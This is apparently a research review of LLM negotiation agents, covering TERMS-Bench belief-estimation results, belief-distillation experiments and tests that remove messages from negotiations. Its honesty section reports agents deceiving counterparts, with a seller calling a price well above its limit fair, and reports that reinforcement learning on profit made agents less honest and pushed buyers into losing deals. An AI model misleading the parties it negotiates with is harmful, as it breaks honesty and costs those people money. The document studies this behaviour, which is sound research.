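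One exchange shows how a sensible template can fail. The buyer offered a 15 percent down payment in return for a trade-in value of $7,000. The seller responded by adding accessories and asking for the trade-in value to go back to $5,000. Both proposals were reasonable, but the seller's reversed the increase in trade-in value that the buyer had asked for. The template made an agent plan its next offer without considering how the other side would reply.

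### Stated beliefs and actual moves

In TERMS-Bench, agents have to infer the opponent's limit and state their estimate in every round, along with estimates of the opponent's urgency and stance. Zhang and colleagues combine the errors in all three into one figure, where 0 is perfect. The error for the limit is the distance between the estimate and the true limit, divided by the range of permitted prices. If prices can run from 0 to 100 and the limit is 70, an estimate of 50 has an error of 0.20.

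Models with more accurate beliefs about the opponent did not reliably get better results. Grok 4.20 had the lowest average error of the 13 models (0.212) and captured 60 percent of the surplus, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest error (0.271) and captured 64 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 came third in accuracy and first in surplus, with 69 percent. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and surplus is about 0.36, too weak to rule out chance with so few models. The combined error is also a crude measure here because mistakes about the opponent's stance made up the largest part of it, so an agent could estimate the opponent's limit well and still score badly.

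The average error in the frontier models' beliefs stayed level or rose over the ten rounds, even as offers accumulated. This may be partly a selection effect, since the easier negotiations end early and leave the harder ones in the later averages.

Because the researchers had written the program, they could also use Bayes' rule to calculate the correct probabilities in each round and give them to the agents. They compared the agents with an ideal player that had the same probabilities and knew the program's rules. The correct probabilities closed only 1 percent of the gap to the ideal player for Claude Opus 4.7, and 18 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. Telling the agents the exact limit, urgency and stance closed about 70 percent of the gap for Opus 4.6 and all of it for Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20. The models could exploit a known limit, but they were much worse at choosing an offer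 when the limit might be any of several values.

Instructions can narrow the gap somewhat. The researchers used an automatic method to rewrite GPT-5's instructions over many trial negotiations. The resulting instructions were to open aggressively, concede in small, shrinking steps, and accept early if the offer was very good. In new negotiations, GPT-5's score rose from 0.674 to 0.776, which closed 38 percent of the gap to a player with full information.

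A third of the TERMS-Bench negotiations had no zone of possible agreement. In these, the agents almost never accepted a losing deal, but most of them seldom ended the talks themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 6 percent of the time and otherwise waited for the program to leave or for time to run out. Since waiting carried no penalty, this doesn't prove that it failed to recognise when no deal was possible. GPT-4o-mini ended all of these negotiations, but it also failed to reach a deal in almost half of the negotiations where one was possible.

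Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, tested more directly whether a stated belief influences an agent's next move. They used transcripts of people dividing food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Each person had a private ranking of the three goods, so there were six possible rankings. Cui and Lin trained a model with 8 billion parameters to assign a probability to each ranking the other person might have, and then to choose a move.

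Cui and Lin measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the truth, where lower is better. Giving all six rankings the same probability scores 0.139. The trained model scored 0.114, and the slower Bayesian system it learned from scored 0.085. A model with 70 billion parameters, working from written instructions alone, scored 0.194, worse than assigning equal probabilities. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the larger model because its probabilities came from the shares of only five sampled answers, so each was a multiple of 20 percent.

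The trained model's moves had little to do with its stated beliefs. The researchers examined 181 turns that called for a decision and worked out which move the model's stated belief implied. The model made that move 42 percent of the time, whether the ranking it considered most likely was correct or wrong. Replacing the stated belief with the truth before the model chose its move changed the move in 1.5 percent of turns, and replacing it with a false belief changed the move in 1.8 percent. A version trained without stating any beliefs matched people's decisions slightly better.

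A reader would therefore learn little from the stated beliefs about why the model made an offer, even though the beliefs were fairly accurate. However, the researchers replayed finished conversations, so the model never faced replies to its own offers. They also scored its moves by their similarity to what people had done, which may not be the most profitable choice. The hidden information was a ranking of three goods, which is much easier to discuss openly than the most a buyer will pay.

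### Taking the messages away

An ignorant buyer's extreme first bid might succeed because of the amount bid or because of the accompanying argument. To separate the two effects, Miceli-Barone and colleagues reran the GPT-5.2 negotiations with and without messages.

| Who knows the other's limit | Price with messages | Price without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Only the seller | 17.8% below the midpoint | 9.5% below |
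| Only the buyer | 7.3% above the midpoint | 5.6% above |

The percentages are fractions of the surplus. For the bicycle, an ignorant buyer would pay 49.66 dollars with messages and 52.15 without them. Removing the messages roughly halved the ignorant buyer's advantage but hardly changed the ignorant seller's. About 60 percent of the combined advantage remained, so most of the effect came from the offers.

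Small differences between these figures mean little, because the same model under the same condition settled 12.6 percent above the midpoint in the main experiment and 7.3 percent above it in the rerun when only the buyer was informed. The loss of half the ignorant buyer's advantage is larger than this variation, but it comes from one model.

Messages made agents worse off in TERMS-Bench. When Zhang and colleagues removed the program's messages but kept its offers unchanged, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 each captured about 4 percentage points more of the surplus in the deals they made, and their agreement rates barely changed. All 13 models also did worse when the program's messages revealed its true stance than when they revealed nothing. The researchers suggest that friendly messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure made their bargaining brittle.

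This test measures only part of the effect of messages. The program's decisions depend on prices, so an agent could be misled by the messages it read but could not influence the program with its own. In the supply-contract game, where both sides could respond to what they read, some of the weaker models lost a few agreements when messages were removed.

### Honesty and training for profit

Agents can use messages to mislead each other. In one of the rice negotiations, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a limit of $1.29 described $1.95 as a fair price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2, which could see both limits, rate how honest informed agents were about their own limits. On the rating scale, 0 means an outright lie, 1 means misleading but technically true, 2 means withholding information without lying, and 4 means helping the other side even at one's own expense. When only one side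 was informed, that side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 in all five models. The uninformed side was somewhat trusting, averaging 2.3 to 2.7 on a similar credulity scale where 2 is neutral.

The informed agents misled their opponents and still got less of the surplus. The experiment included no honest agents for comparison, so it can't rule out that they would have got even less by being honest. Comparing the five models doesn't show whether honesty would have helped either. Each model played against itself, so its average share over both roles had to be close to half however honest it was.

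The ratings are more reliable for comparing groups of negotiations than for judging a single one. A second model, GLM 5.2, rated the same negotiations, and the two judges ranked 16 sets of negotiations in almost the same order. But the model judges disagreed about what counts as a lie. In a sample of 640 negotiations, 3 percent of GPT-5.2's seller ratings were 0, compared with 25 percent of Claude Fable 5's. One of the researchers also rated 20 negotiations, most of them chosen because the judges disagreed. GPT-5.2 gave the same score as the researcher 27 percent of the time, and Fable 5 did 56 percent of the time. The researcher was stricter than any of the models, so the agents may have been less honest than the published averages suggest.

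Training for profit lowered the honesty scores further. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, with its share of the surplus as the reward and zero for a failed negotiation. The reward did not depend on what the agent said. They used two training methods, GRPO and CISPO, and the table shows the results against an untrained opponent when the trained side knew both limits.

| Trained agent | Price moved in its favour by | Change in honesty score |
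|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | 45% of the surplus | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | 46% of the surplus | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | 35% of the surplus | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | 47% of the surplus | −0.72 |

The seller trained with CISPO pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average. For the bicycle, this would be a price of about 70.75 dollars. The reward encouraged such deals because the seller's score kept rising after the price passed the buyer's limit. The deals also required a buyer willing to bid more than the good was worth to it, a mistake that the strongest models never made in the supply-contract game. Even against this weak opponent, the seller's aggression lowered its agreement rate by 28 percentage points.

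The researchers also trained a single model to play both roles against itself. Prices moved in the seller's favour, and fewer negotiations succeeded. With CISPO, the share of the surplus that the two sides realised fell from 90 to 83 percent when only the buyer was informed.

The trained agents depended on messages more than GPT-5.2 did. Without messages, the CISPO buyer lost nearly all the advantage it had when only it was informed, and the price moved from 22 percent of the surplus below the midpoint to 1 percent below. The CISPO seller's agreement rate fell from 76 to 30 percent when the seller was informed, and from 63 to 2.5 percent when the buyer was. The informed seller's remaining deals closed at almost the same price as before, so the messages had not raised its price but had apparently made buyers willing to accept it.

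The messages may not have contained much persuasion. In a published example from the model that learned both roles, the trained agent wrote nearly the same bland pleasantries as the untrained one, and only its offers were more extreme. A judge that reads the whole negotiation may therefore have lowered the honesty score partly because of the prices. The agents had also trained only in negotiations that included messages, so some of the collapse in deals may be due to the unfamiliar situation.

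The price changes were in the same direction for goods costing up to $10,000, and honesty fell at every price level. The training used only one small model with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so larger models that reason before answering could respond differently to the same reward.
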